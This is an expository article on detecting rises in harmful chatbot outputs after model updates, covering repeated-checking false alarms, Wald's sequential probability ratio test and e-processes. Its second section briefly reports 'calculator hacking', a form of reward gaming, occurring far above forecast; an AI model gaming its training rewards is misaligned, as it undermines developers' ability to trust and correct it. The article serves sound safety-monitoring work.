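# Detecting a rise in harmful AI outputs after a model update with sequential tests and e-values

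## What is being counted, and why does checking it repeatedly cause false alarms?

Companies that run AI chatbots regularly replace the underlying model, and the new one can produce harmful outputs more often than the old one did. Testing before release catches some of these changes. To catch the rest, developers sample the live product's outputs, have a classifier or a second language model (the judge) label each one as harmful or harmless, and track the share of harmful ones on a dashboard. The statistical problem is to decide when a rise in that share is real. Sequential testing, the branch of statistics for analysing data as they arrive, grew out of munitions testing in the Second World War. Its newest tools, e-values and e-processes, got their names only around 2020.

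Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe such a set-up at OpenAI. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four model releases, using a GPT-5 judge to look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They compared the rates after release with forecasts made by having each new model answer old conversations. Most forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the rewards used in training. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 outputs and the real rate was 35.2, which is a good reason to keep counting after release.

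An incident is an output that the developer's policy counts as harmful. The incident rate is the share of outputs that are incidents, and the baseline rate is its level before the update. Suppose a hypothetical developer has a baseline rate of 10 incidents per 100,000 outputs, and the judge grades 100,000 outputs a day. After an update, the developer fears that the rate has doubled to 20 per 100,000. It wants an alarm if the rate has doubled, but will accept at most a 1% chance of an alarm if nothing has changed. The baseline rate is of a realistic order of magnitude. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages, also 10 in 100,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, although these are signs of distress in users, not harmful outputs.

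### A rate across traffic, not a verdict on one conversation

Detecting a rise in harmful outputs is a different job from deciding whether one particular conversation is harmful, so that somebody can block it or help the user. In the second job every label matters, and individual labels are unreliable when harm is rare. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 is ill, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose one output in 10,000 is harmful, and the judge catches nine in ten of these but wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000. Out of 100,000 outputs, it flags 9 harmful ones and about 100 harmless ones, so only about one flag in twelve is right.

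The developer with the dashboard needs to know whether the rate of incidents has risen, and even perfect verdicts on individual outputs wouldn't settle that. Suppose the judge makes no errors and finds 14 incidents on the first day after the update. At the old rate of ten a day, 14 or more turn up on 14% of days by chance. At the doubled rate of twenty a day, 14 or fewer turn up on 10% of days. Reading the 14 transcripts may be worthwhile for other reasons, but it won't help the developer decide between the two rates, because an individual incident looks the same under either.

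This arithmetic treats incidents as independent and the baseline rate as known and constant. Real traffic does not fit these assumptions well. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often changed more while one model was in use than from one model to the next, though changes to system prompts make that comparison less clear.

### One test, run once

The textbook approach tests a null hypothesis, which here is that the update did not raise the incident rate. The developer decides in advance to grade one day's outputs and count the incidents. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a count at least as high as the one observed. It is 2.7% for 17 incidents and 0.7% for 19. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the update was harmless. With the limit, α, set at 1%, the developer raises the alarm when the p-value is 1% or less, which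 happens at 19 or more incidents.

A false alarm is an alarm raised when the null hypothesis is true, and this rule has a 0.7% chance of one. Lowering the alarm threshold to 18 would raise that chance to 1.4%. Counts are whole numbers, so no threshold gives a chance in between.

The developer can also miss a real rise. If the rate has doubled, the day's count averages 20 and reaches the threshold of 19 only 62% of the time. This 62% is the test's power against a doubling, and the developer misses the rise in the other 38% of cases. More data increases the power. Over two days, the developer expects 20 incidents at the old rate and 40 at the doubled rate. With a threshold of 32, the power is 91% and the false-alarm probability is 0.8%. However, the detection delay, which is the time between the rise and the alarm, increases to two days.

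### What peeking does to the test

Those percentages hold for a developer who looks once, at the end. People with a dashboard are tempted to check repeatedly and stop when the result looks significant. This is called peeking, and it quickly invalidates the guarantee. Testing after day one and again after day two gives a 1.3% chance of at least one false alarm, which is already over the limit even though each test alone stays under it.

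If the dashboard refreshes after every output, a single incident among the first 100 outputs sets off the alarm, because its p-value is just below 1%. Those outputs take 86 seconds, and the chance of a false alarm in that time is 1.0%, the developer's entire allowance. Two incidents among the first 1,485 outputs would also set off the alarm, as would three among the first 4,360. The chance of a false alarm rises to 1.9% after 21 minutes and 2.5% after about an hour.

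*Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) explains why repeated checking causes false alarms. P<sub>n</sub> is the p-value after n outputs. If the developer fixes n beforehand, the probability that P<sub>n</sub> ≤ α is at most α. But someone who keeps checking may stop at τ, the first time the p-value falls to α or below. Because τ depends on the same random outputs as the p-value, the guarantee for each fixed n does not carry over to P<sub>τ</sub>.

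Statisticians had long known that repeated testing causes false alarms, but they argued about it with few numbers until Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated some in 1969. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (Ludbrook, 2003) reproduces their figures, and *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives a longer series for normally distributed data. In both, the analyst repeats a test at the 5% level as data accumulate, and there is no true effect to find.

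| Number of looks | False alarms, normal data (Pocock) | False alarms, yes/no data, one look per pair of subjects (Ludbrook) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | – |
| 5 | 14% | – |
| 10 | 19% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 25% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 32% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 37% | 22.7% |
| 1,000 | 53% | – |
| unlimited | 100% | – |

Incidents are yes/no data too, and the figures in the right-hand column are much lower. Part of the reason is that the early looks came after very few pairs, and with five pairs or fewer, no result of a yes/no comparison can reach the 5% level. Counts of rare incidents have no such protection, as the alarm in the first minute and a half shows. A developer who looks once a day expects about ten incidents between looks, which brings the count closer to the normal case. Pocock says that broadly similar results hold for any type of response. His rule of thumb is that ten looks at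 the 1% level carry about the same risk as a single look at 5%. The developer who checks once a day would therefore be at roughly five times the limit after ten days.

The last row of the table looks odd at first. How can a test that is right 95% of the time be certain to fail? Measure the surplus of incidents in standard deviations:

Z<sub>n</sub> = (incidents so far − incidents expected) / √(incidents expected)

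If nothing has changed, Z<sub>n</sub> varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1, however large n gets. Its values on days 9 and 10 have a correlation of 0.95 because they share nine days of data. The correlation is only 0.32 between days 1 and 10, and 0.1 between days 1 and 100. Each tenfold increase in data is therefore close to a fresh draw, with about the same chance of landing above the bar as the last one, so a test that runs long enough will eventually raise a false alarm. Pocock's figures are consistent with this: going from 10 looks to 100 triggers a false alarm in 22% of the tests that had not yet raised one, and going from 100 to 1,000 does so in 25% of the rest.

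Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, uses the law of the iterated logarithm to show that if sampling never stops, Z<sub>n</sub> will exceed any fixed threshold infinitely often, with probability 1. His example is a threshold of 3.09 standard deviations. Z<sub>n</sub> has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding it at a single check, but will eventually exceed it if checking continues indefinitely. To prevent this, the threshold must rise as the data accumulate.

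Nobody monitors forever, so the false alarm rate in practice is below 100%, but it is still large. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, show a commercial dashboard for A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on randomly chosen users. The line on the dashboard crossed the 95% mark even though the two versions were identical. They report that repeated checking more than doubles the false positive rate with 10,000 samples. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports a similar simulation for survey experiments. Simulated respondents choose at random, and the analyst computes a p-value after every tenth respondent from the 100th to the 2,500th. Ordinary p-values give false positives far more often than the nominal 5%. The rate stays below 5% with an anytime-valid method, whose guarantee holds however often people look.

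### Why waiting is a poor remedy

A team could avoid these false alarms by fixing the sample size in advance and not looking at the results until it runs a single test at the end. Clinical trials often use a compromise, the group-sequential test, which allows a planned number of looks with a stricter threshold. But people are bad at sticking to such plans. Pocock reports a survey of 40 cancer trials in which 33 had analysed their results while the trial was still running, and 22 of the 38 that answered a question about stopping rules had none. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that developers at Netflix repeatedly ran tests designed to be run once, hoping to catch faults early. Robbins describes an unscrupulous experimenter who tricks a statistician by stopping at the right moment, and adds that the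 two are often the same person. Ramdas and Wang point out that nobody can enforce a ban on looking early.

Developers have a good reason to check the data before a planned test ends, because waiting can prolong harm. Pocock writes that cancer researchers generally consider it unethical to wait for the last patient before drawing any conclusion, and a harmful model raises the same problem. Suppose a developer plans a test with 90% power to detect a 20% rise, from 10 graded incidents a day to 12. That takes about 35 days of grading. If the update has actually raised the rate fivefold, six hours of data would be enough to detect the rise with 93% power, but a developer who keeps to the plan leaves the model running for more than 34 more days. If one output in a hundred is graded, users encounter 4,000 extra incidents a day, or 140,000 by the time of the test. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update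 of GPT-4o within days, and a statistical protocol should allow that.

If the developer plans for the fivefold rise instead, a single test after six hours would catch the 20% rise about 1% of the time, which is hardly more often than it would raise a false alarm. Lindon and colleagues describe the same problem in software releases, where testing too early misses small faults and testing too late lets large ones do harm before they are found. To set a test date in advance, the developer has to guess the size of a rise they know nothing about yet.

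### What a monitor has to provide

Johari and colleagues conclude that users are right to want to watch their data, and that statistical methods should accommodate this. The developer's 1% limit must therefore cover the whole period of monitoring and any number of looks. Every false alarm makes engineers search transcripts for a fault that isn't there, and may lead the developer to take a good model out of service. Lindon and colleagues want a strict limit because frequent false alerts mean more manual work and slower releases.

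The detection delay also has to be short, and shorter for a large rise than for a small one, without the developer having to specify the size beforehand. This conflicts with the limit on false alarms. Continuous checking requires a higher threshold than a single test, so at any given moment the developer needs more incidents to reach it. In return, the developer can stop as soon as the threshold is reached.

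An alarm alone is not enough to decide whether to roll the model back that night or investigate in the morning. That depends on how high the incident rate now is, and Lindon and colleagues consider estimation as important as the test. The number on the dashboard at the moment of the alarm is a poor estimate, because the alarm goes off only when the count is high. On day one it takes at least 19 incidents to set off the alarm, so if the true rate is 15 a day, every alarm that day comes with a reading that is too high. The developer therefore needs an interval for the incident rate that remains valid whenever the alarm goes off, which has to be wider than the textbook interval.

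## How does Wald's sequential probability ratio test decide when to stop?

The sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses directly instead of using a p-value. After grading each output, the developer calculates how many times more probable the data so far are if the incident rate has doubled than if it has stayed the same. If this likelihood ratio reaches an upper boundary, the developer stops and raises the alarm. If it falls to a lower boundary, the developer stops and concludes that the rate hasn't doubled. Otherwise, the developer keeps grading. The boundaries already account for checking after every output, so the test needs no separate correction for repeated checks.

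*A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020) traces the test to a wartime problem raised by Captain Garret Schuyler of the US Navy, who wanted a rule, fixed in advance, for ending a firing trial early. He took the problem to the Statistical Research Group, a team at Columbia University that advised the military. The group's director, W. Allen Wallis, whose recollections are quoted in Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians Survivorship Bias and Sequential Analysis* (2020), worked on it with the economist Milton Friedman. They decided it might be beyond them mathematically and took it to their colleague Abraham Wald. Wald first suspected that sequential tests would be less powerful than existing ones, but a day later he phoned to say that they were more powerful and that he knew how to build them. The theory first appeared in a restricted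 report in 1943, and then publicly in Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

### The likelihood ratio for incidents

Let p<sub>0</sub> be the baseline rate and p<sub>1</sub> the raised rate that the developer wants to catch, here 0.0001 and 0.0002. If outputs are independent, the probability of a whole record is the product of the probabilities of its outputs. After n outputs with k incidents, the likelihood ratio is therefore

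L<sub>n</sub> = (p<sub>1</sub>/p<sub>0</sub>)<sup>k</sup> × ((1 − p<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − p<sub>0</sub>))<sup>n−k</sup>

The ratio starts at 1. Each incident multiplies it by p<sub>1</sub>/p<sub>0</sub>, which is 2, and each harmless output multiplies it by (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − p<sub>0</sub>), which is about 0.9999. About 6,930 harmless outputs cancel one incident. The two effects balance at a rate of 14.4 incidents per 100,000 outputs, so the ratio tends to grow if the true rate is above that and shrink if it is below.

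A single incident among the first 100 outputs set off the p-value alarm, but it raises the ratio only to 1.98. Fourteen incidents on day one give a ratio of 0.74, which slightly favours the old rate. Nineteen incidents, the alarm threshold for the one-day test, give a ratio of about 24.

### Where the boundaries come from

The developer now has to choose β, the highest acceptable probability of missing a doubling, as well as α. With α = 1% and β = 10%, Wald's boundaries are

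- upper: B = (1 − β)/α = 90
- lower: A = β/(1 − α) ≈ 0.101

To see why they limit the errors, consider all the records of outputs that end in an alarm. Each of them has a likelihood ratio of at least B, so it is at least B times as probable at the doubled rate as at the baseline rate. Adding up over all these records gives

P<sub>1</sub>(alarm) ≥ B × P<sub>0</sub>(alarm)

where P<sub>1</sub> means the probability at the doubled rate and P<sub>0</sub> the probability at the baseline rate. The false-alarm probability is therefore at most P<sub>1</sub>(alarm)/B. The same sum over records that end at the lower boundary shows that the probability of a miss is at most A × P<sub>0</sub>(no alarm). Lehmann (2012), in *Sequential Probability Ratio Tests*, also supplies the missing step, that the test is certain to end eventually. Wald's boundaries come from treating both inequalities as equations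 and solving for A and B.

After n graded outputs, the test raises an alarm if the number of incidents has reached 6.5 + n/6,930 and gives the all-clear if it has fallen to n/6,930 − 3.3. These limits are parallel lines, and the test continues while the count stays between them. An alarm needs at least seven incidents, and seven are enough only within about the first 3,500 outputs, which take about 50 minutes to grade. The earliest all-clear takes 22,900 outputs without an incident. At the end of day one, 21 or more incidents mean an alarm, 11 or fewer mean an all-clear, and with 12 to 20 the developer keeps grading.

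The equations are approximate because the ratio can jump past a boundary instead of landing exactly on it. For example, one incident can take it from 89 to 178. Because of this overshoot, Wald's boundaries guarantee neither error limit, as Fischer and Ramdas (2024) point out in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*. The boundaries guarantee only that the two error probabilities add up to no more than α + β and that neither is far over its limit. Here, the probability is at most 1.1% for a false alarm and 10.1% for a miss. Fischer and Ramdas object that software packages use these boundaries even though many trials need a strict limit on false alarms. Boundaries of 1/α and β, here 100 and 0.1, guarantee both limits.

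Lehmann considered the possible excess over the error limits negligible. He thought the more serious risk was that the error probabilities would be smaller than required, so the test would use more data than necessary. The running example supports this. Harmless outputs lower the ratio in tiny steps, so there is practically no overshoot at the lower boundary, and overshoot at the upper boundary only makes false alarms rarer. The actual probabilities are about 0.8% for a false alarm and 10.02% for a miss. The second is slightly over the limit, but I doubt any developer would care.

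### How much data the test needs

The sample size is now random, but its average is easy to approximate. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is a sum of independent steps: +0.693 for an incident and −0.0001 for a harmless output. Wald proved that the expected value of such a sum when the test stops equals the expected number of steps times the average step. Since the sum is then close to ln B or ln A, the expected number of outputs N is

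E(N) ≈ [P(alarm) × ln B + P(no alarm) × ln A] / (average step)

If the rate has doubled, the average step is 0.0000386 and the numerator is 0.9 × 4.50 − 0.1 × 2.29 = 3.82, so the test needs about 99,000 outputs on average. If nothing has changed, the average step is −0.0000307 and the numerator is 0.01 × 4.50 − 0.99 × 2.29 = −2.22, so it needs about 72,000. A fixed-size test with the same error limits needs about 171,000 by the usual normal approximation. On average, the developer therefore grades roughly 40% fewer outputs after a bad update and almost 60% fewer after a harmless one.

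All three figures are slightly too low. With overshoot included, the averages are about 105,000 and 73,000. The fixed-size test needs about 186,000 because its threshold has to be a whole number of incidents. These corrections hardly change the savings. Lehmann gives a similar comparison for much more common events, with rates of 5% and 17% and error limits of 5% and 10%. Wald's test takes 30 or 31 observations on average, compared with 57 for the fixed-size test.

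An individual run can last much longer than the average. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, proves that the probability of still being undecided after n observations shrinks at least exponentially in n, so extremely long runs are rare. But Wojton and colleagues cite a US military handbook's advice that testers budget for the longest test they can allow, not the expected one. The same advice applies to a developer who is paying for a judge.

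### What Wald and Wolfowitz proved

No other test with the same error probabilities needs fewer observations on average than Wald's test, whether the null hypothesis or the alternative is true. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved this in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* for independent observations from a single distribution, when each hypothesis specifies that distribution completely. The result covers every test of the same two hypotheses, sequential or not, whose false alarm and miss probabilities are no higher than the actual probabilities for Wald's test and whose expected sample sizes are finite.

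The MIT notes call this result unexpectedly strong. At fixed error probabilities, a developer can't get faster alarms after bad updates by accepting slower all-clears after good ones.

Lehmann's proof explains why the boundaries are constant. It assigns a loss to each observation and each kind of mistake, and an initial probability to the null hypothesis. After each output, the tester either stops or observes another. Losses from past observations can't be recovered, and the supply of future outputs looks the same as it did at the start. The best choice therefore depends only on the current probability of the null hypothesis, which depends on the data only through the likelihood ratio. It is best to continue while the ratio is inside a fixed interval. *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma, 2025) gives a more elementary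 argument for a coin with a known amount of bias in an unknown direction. In that case, Wald's test is to toss the coin until the numbers of heads and tails differ by a set amount.

The theorem applies to the test's actual error probabilities. With boundaries of 90 and 0.101, the developer has the fastest possible test for a false-alarm probability of 0.8%, not for the 1% they were willing to accept. Fischer and Ramdas recover some of the lost speed by enlarging the ratio's steps wherever overshoot leaves room to do so. In their simulations with normally distributed data, this saved between 3% and 12% of the sample for a version of the test without a lower boundary.

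### When the true rate is neither of the two

The developer has to specify both rates in advance, and the true rate may well differ from both. The following figures include overshoot and are for the test designed to detect a doubling from 10 to 20.

| True rate per 100,000 | Chance of an alarm | Average outputs before stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8% | 73,000 |
| 12 | 6% | 110,000 |
| 15 | 42% | 160,000 |
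| 20 | 90% | 105,000 |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 19,000 |

The chance of an alarm increases with the rate, as Lehmann proves for a broad class of problems that includes this one. The false-alarm limit therefore also holds for every rate below 10, and the limit on misses holds for every rate above 20. A fivefold rise ends the test in less than five hours on average, even though the test wasn't designed for a rise that large.

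The optimality theorem does not cover true rates between the two hypothesized rates, where the test is slowest. In this case it still needs fewer observations on average than the fixed-size test, but that isn't guaranteed. In one of Lehmann's examples, the hypothesized rates are 40% and 60%, and both error limits are 0.5%. If the true rate is 50%, Wald's test takes 170 observations on average, while the fixed-size test takes 160.

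The row for 12 incidents is the most troubling. The test will usually give an all-clear despite a 20% rise, and collecting more data would not help, because 12 is below the balance point of 14.4, so the ratio tends to shrink. The same row also shows that if the developer misjudged the baseline and the normal rate was 12 all along, an update that changes nothing has a 6% chance of setting off the alarm, six times the limit.

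Independence matters just as much. Suppose incidents always arrive in pairs, perhaps because users retry a prompt that worked, while the overall rate stays at 10 per 100,000. Each pair then multiplies the ratio by four, and the false-alarm probability rises from 0.8% to about 6%. The developer could in principle replace the simple product with the joint probability of the whole record under each hypothesis. Lai (2009), in *Martingales in Sequential Analysis and Time Series, 1945–1985*, notes that the key property of the likelihood ratio carries over to dependent data in this form. But this requires a correct model of the dependence, which would be hard to get for chatbot traffic.

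### Watching after a boundary is crossed

The limits of 1% and 10% apply to a test that ends the first time the ratio reaches either boundary. Monitoring usually continues after that. If the developer resets the ratio to 1 after each all-clear and starts again, each round has a 0.8% chance of a false alarm. After 30 rounds, or about three weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 21%.

The false-alarm guarantee still holds if the developer leaves the ratio running instead of resetting it. Any record on which the ratio reaches 100 is, up to that point, at least 100 times as probable at the doubled rate as at the baseline rate. The total probability of all such records cannot exceed 1 at the doubled rate, so it cannot exceed 1% at the baseline rate. This argument does not depend on a lower boundary or an end date. If the rate has doubled, the ratio is certain to reach 100 eventually,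 after about 126,000 outputs on average. The two-sided test is faster, at 105,000 outputs, but it misses one doubling in ten.

A fixed threshold works here, although it fails for the standardised surplus Z<sub>n</sub>, because of how the likelihood ratio behaves when nothing has changed. The expected value of its next multiplier is then

p<sub>0</sub> × (p<sub>1</sub>/p<sub>0</sub>) + (1 − p<sub>0</sub>) × (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − p<sub>0</sub>) = p<sub>1</sub> + (1 − p<sub>1</sub>) = 1

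so the ratio's expected value stays at 1 however long the monitoring lasts. Its typical value falls. Lai credits the mathematician Joseph Doob with showing that, for independent observations from one distribution, the ratio tends to zero with probability 1. It therefore doesn't keep returning to high values as Z<sub>n</sub> does.

Without a lower boundary, the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the rate is unchanged, since a doubled rate may not have triggered one yet. A low ratio is still evidence against a doubling because, by the same argument with the hypotheses swapped, if the rate has doubled, the chance that the ratio ever falls to 0.1 is at most 10%.

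The developer can therefore read the ratio as a measure of evidence at any time, even before it reaches a boundary. With 19 incidents on day one, the ratio is 24, which means the data are 24 times as probable at the doubled rate as at the original rate. An unchanged model has at most a one-in-24 chance of ever producing a ratio that high. Engineers can start reading transcripts based on that evidence while the count continues. E-processes extend this kind of running evidence to more complicated hypotheses. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal sequential tests yield log-optimal e-processes*, trace sequential testing with e-processes back to Wald's comparison of two fixed alternatives.

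## Why can an e-process be checked at any time?

An e-process is like the fortune of a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis. The gambler starts with one unit and, before the judge grades each output, may bet part of the fortune that the output is an incident. If the update did not raise the incident rate, the odds are fair and the gambler can't expect to make money. If the fortune grows to 100 units, either the gambler has been very lucky or the rate has gone up. In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) call this approach "testing by betting" and measure evidence by the gambler's winnings.

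### Betting on the next output

At the baseline rate, one output in 10,000 is an incident, so a fair bet pays back 10,000 times the stake if the next output is an incident and nothing if it is harmless. Suppose the gambler stakes 0.01% of the fortune every time. If the output is harmless, the gambler loses the stake. If it is an incident, the bet pays back as much as the whole fortune, roughly doubling it.

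More generally, let p<sub>0</sub> be the baseline rate, and let x be 1 for an incident and 0 for a harmless output. A gambler who stakes a share λp<sub>0</sub> of the fortune keeps the rest and gets back λ times the fortune if x is 1. Each output therefore multiplies the fortune by

1 − λp<sub>0</sub> + λx = 1 + λ(x − p<sub>0</sub>)

The bet size λ can be anything from 0, where the gambler stakes nothing, to 1/p<sub>0</sub> (10,000 here), where the gambler stakes everything. The gambler can change λ for each output but has to choose it before seeing that output's label.

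The likelihood ratio in Wald's test is a special case. If p<sub>1</sub> is the raised rate and λ = (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>)/(p<sub>0</sub>(1 − p<sub>0</sub>)), each output multiplies the fortune and the likelihood ratio by the same factor. If p<sub>1</sub> is twice p<sub>0</sub>, λ is 1.0001. The best λ depends on how far the rate has risen, which the developer doesn't know.

### E-values, test martingales and e-processes

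An e-value is a nonnegative number, calculated from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The payoff of a one-unit bet at fair odds is an e-value. Ramdas and Wang note that the "e" can stand for expectation or evidence.

A test martingale is a sequence of fortunes W<sub>0</sub>, W<sub>1</sub>, W<sub>2</sub>, … that starts at 1, never becomes negative and, if the null hypothesis is true, satisfies

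E[W<sub>n</sub> | the first n − 1 outputs] = W<sub>n−1</sub>

At fair odds, the gambler expects to have the same amount after the next bet as now, whatever has happened so far. If the odds are fair or unfavourable, the expected amount is the same or smaller, and the sequence of amounts is called a test supermartingale.

An e-process is a sequence whose value is an e-value at every stopping time. A stopping time is the moment given by any rule for stopping that depends only on what has happened so far. The rule can be "stop at the first incident after midnight" but not "stop just before the next incident", which would require knowing the future.

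Every test supermartingale is an e-process, but there are other e-processes. Some null hypotheses are so broad that no single bet can be fair under every possibility they allow and still make money. Ramdas and colleagues describe a method for these cases in which the gambler plays a separate game against each possibility and counts only the smallest of the resulting fortunes. Incident monitoring doesn't need this, because one game covers every rate up to the baseline.

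### Ville's inequality

The guarantee for continuous checking comes from a result called Ville's inequality. If the null hypothesis is true,

P(W<sub>n</sub> ≥ 1/α for some n) ≤ α

With α at 1%, the gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever turning one unit into 100, however long the game lasts.

The proof takes only a few lines. Let τ be the first time the fortune reaches 1/α, and suppose the gambler stops betting at that point. Staking nothing is also a fair bet, so the expected fortune after n outputs is still at most 1. If the fortune has reached 1/α by then, the gambler holds at least 1/α. Otherwise, the gambler holds at least zero. Therefore

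1 ≥ E[fortune after n outputs] ≥ (1/α) × P(τ ≤ n)

and P(τ ≤ n) is at most α. This holds for every n, so it also holds for the chance of ever reaching 1/α. The second step is Markov's inequality, which says that a nonnegative quantity with a mean of at most 1 can reach 1/α with probability at most α.

The proof of Ville's inequality requires that the gambler's fortune never fall below zero. With unlimited credit and time, a gambler betting on a fair coin could double the stake after every loss, stop once ahead, and be certain to profit eventually. The gambler in Ville's inequality cannot borrow and stays at zero after losing everything.

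### Looking, stopping and resuming

The inequality covers the whole history of the fortune, so its guarantee holds however often anyone looks. The dashboard can refresh after every output, and the developer can stop the test for unplanned reasons, such as a news story or an exhausted grading budget.

A p-value doesn't allow this, because it depends on what the experimenter would have done if the data had come out differently. Ramdas and Wang give the example of a coin that lands heads, heads, tails and then heads five times. If the plan was to toss it eight times, the p-value for a bias towards heads is 0.035. If the plan was to stop after five heads in a row, it is 0.078. Someone who finds the results in an old file without the plan can't tell which p-value is right. A gambler who started with one unit and bet throughout as if heads had an 80% chance would have 10.7 units under either plan.

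Monitoring can also resume after a break. If the developer stops grading with the fortune at 6 and starts again two weeks later, the new bets begin with those 6 units, so the fortune must grow by a further factor of about 17 to reach 100. Ramdas and Wang prove that the combined record is still an e-process, even if someone designs the new bets after studying all the earlier data and decides to continue because the results looked promising. Monitoring can stop and resume in this way any number of times.

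The developer can still break the guarantee by choosing λ after seeing the label, or by leaving out outputs because of how the judge graded them. Restarting at 1 after a run of losses also breaks it, as it did in Wald's test, because the developer has then staked two units instead of one to reach a fortune of 100.

### Which incident rates the guarantee covers

Let r be the probability that the next output is an incident, given everything seen so far. The expected multiplier is then

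1 + λ(r − p<sub>0</sub>)

which is at most 1 whenever r is at most p<sub>0</sub>. The guarantee therefore covers every incident rate up to the baseline, not only the baseline itself. It doesn't require outputs to be independent or the rate to be constant. The rate can vary between night and day, or depend on earlier outputs, as long as r never exceeds p<sub>0</sub>.

This condition is weaker than independence, but a low average rate isn't enough to satisfy it. If incidents arrive in pairs, the overall rate can stay at 10 per 100,000 while the chance of another incident right after the first is close to 100%. The gambler then wins the second bet at odds of 10,000 to 1 almost every time, which is why pairs caused so many false alarms in Wald's test. Real traffic may or may not meet the condition.

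Setting the baseline high protects against false alarms but slows detection. Suppose the developer bets on a rise from 10 to 20, but the normal rate is 8. If the update doesn't change the rate, the expected fortune shrinks to 0.14 by the end of the first day, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is about 0.05%. But if the update doubles the rate to 16, the fortune takes more than four days on average to reach 100.

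If the rate goes from 10 to 20, the logarithm of the fortune rises by an average of 0.0000386 per output, as in Wald's test. This average is the growth rate of the e-process. The logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so the fortune takes about 119,000 outputs to reach 100. Grading that many outputs takes 29 hours. They contain about 24 incidents, compared with 12 at the baseline rate. The 24 incidents multiply the fortune by 17 million, and the harmless outputs divide it by about 150,000. These figures ignore overshoot, which raises the average number of outputs needed to the 126,000 given earlier.

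### Reading an e-value beside a p-value

Large e-values and small p-values are both evidence against the null hypothesis. The table compares them for different numbers of incidents on the first day, using the bet on a doubling. The labels follow the statistician Harold Jeffreys's rule of thumb for likelihood ratios, which Ramdas and Wang suggest for e-values of this kind.

| Incidents on day one | p-value for a single planned test | E-value | Jeffreys's label |
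|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14% | 0.74 | supports the null hypothesis |
| 17 | 2.7% | 6.0 | substantial |
| 19 | 0.7% | 24 | strong |
| 21 | 0.16% | 95 | very strong |
| 22 | 0.07% | 190 | decisive |

Dividing 1 by an e-value, and capping the result at 1, gives a valid p-value. With 19 incidents this is 4.2%, six times the p-value of the planned test. Ramdas and Wang explain the gap in terms of betting. A ticket that costs one unit and pays 1/r if the p-value is r or less is a fair bet for any level r chosen in advance. The ordinary p-value corresponds to picking the ticket that would have paid most after the result is known, while an e-value is the payoff of a bet placed beforehand. For the same reason, 1 divided by a p-value is not generally an e-value. If the null hypothesis is true and the p-value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected value of its reciprocal is infinite.

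To turn a p-value p into an e-value, the developer needs a function that discounts the evidence to account for hindsight, such as 1/√p − 1. This function turns the p-value of 0.7% for 19 incidents into an e-value of about 11. Each conversion loses evidence. For example, a p-value of 1% becomes an e-value of 9, which converts back to a p-value of 11%. Ramdas and Wang advise against converting in both directions.

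A p-value and an e-value can disagree about which hypothesis the data favour, because an e-value depends on the bet. With 17 incidents on the first day, the p-value of 2.7% suggests a rise, and so does the fortune of 6 from a bet on a doubling. But a gambler who bet on a fivefold rise would have about three millionths of a unit left, because 17 incidents are far more probable at a rate of 10 than at 50. A low e-value is therefore evidence against the rise the gambler bet on, but the rate may still have gone up by less.

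The developer can also track a p-value that is valid at any time by dividing 1 by the highest fortune so far. If the fortune peaked at 60 and has since fallen to 5, this p-value stays at 1.7%. Ramdas and Wang say that such a p-value exaggerates the evidence, like judging a company by the most money it has ever had. An alarm does rely on the peak, so the 1% guarantee applies even if the fortune drops right after reaching 100. But the current fortune is a better measure of how strong the evidence is now.

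### The cost of the 1/α threshold

At the end of the first day, the single planned test needs 19 incidents to raise an alarm and the e-process needs 22. If the rate has doubled, the e-process raises an alarm at some point during the day about 49% of the time, compared with 62% for the planned test. Unlike the planned test, the e-process can continue the next day.

Some of this lost power buys the right to keep looking, but the threshold is also stricter than it needs to be. De la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, show exactly where the slack comes from. For a test supermartingale and an alarm threshold b, they prove that if the null hypothesis is true,

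1 = b × P(alarm by time n) + V + D + R

The equation accounts for the gambler's original unit. V is the expected overshoot above b, counted as zero if there is no alarm. D is the expected loss from unfavourable odds before an alarm. R is the expected fortune still in play at time n, counted as zero if there has been an alarm. Dropping V, D and R, which are never negative, gives Ville's inequality.

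In the running example, if the true rate is exactly 10, the odds are fair and D is zero. By the end of the first day, alarms account for about 0.39 of the unit, overshoot for 0.10, and R for the remaining 0.51. For a likelihood ratio, R equals the probability that the alarm would not yet have gone off if the rate had doubled. If monitoring never ends, R shrinks to zero, and alarms account for 0.79 and overshoot for 0.21. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore 0.79% rather than 1%. Larger bets overshoot more, so a bet on a fivefold rise has a false-alarm probability of only about 0.6%. If the true rate is 8, unfavourable odds eventually account for 0.93 of the unit.

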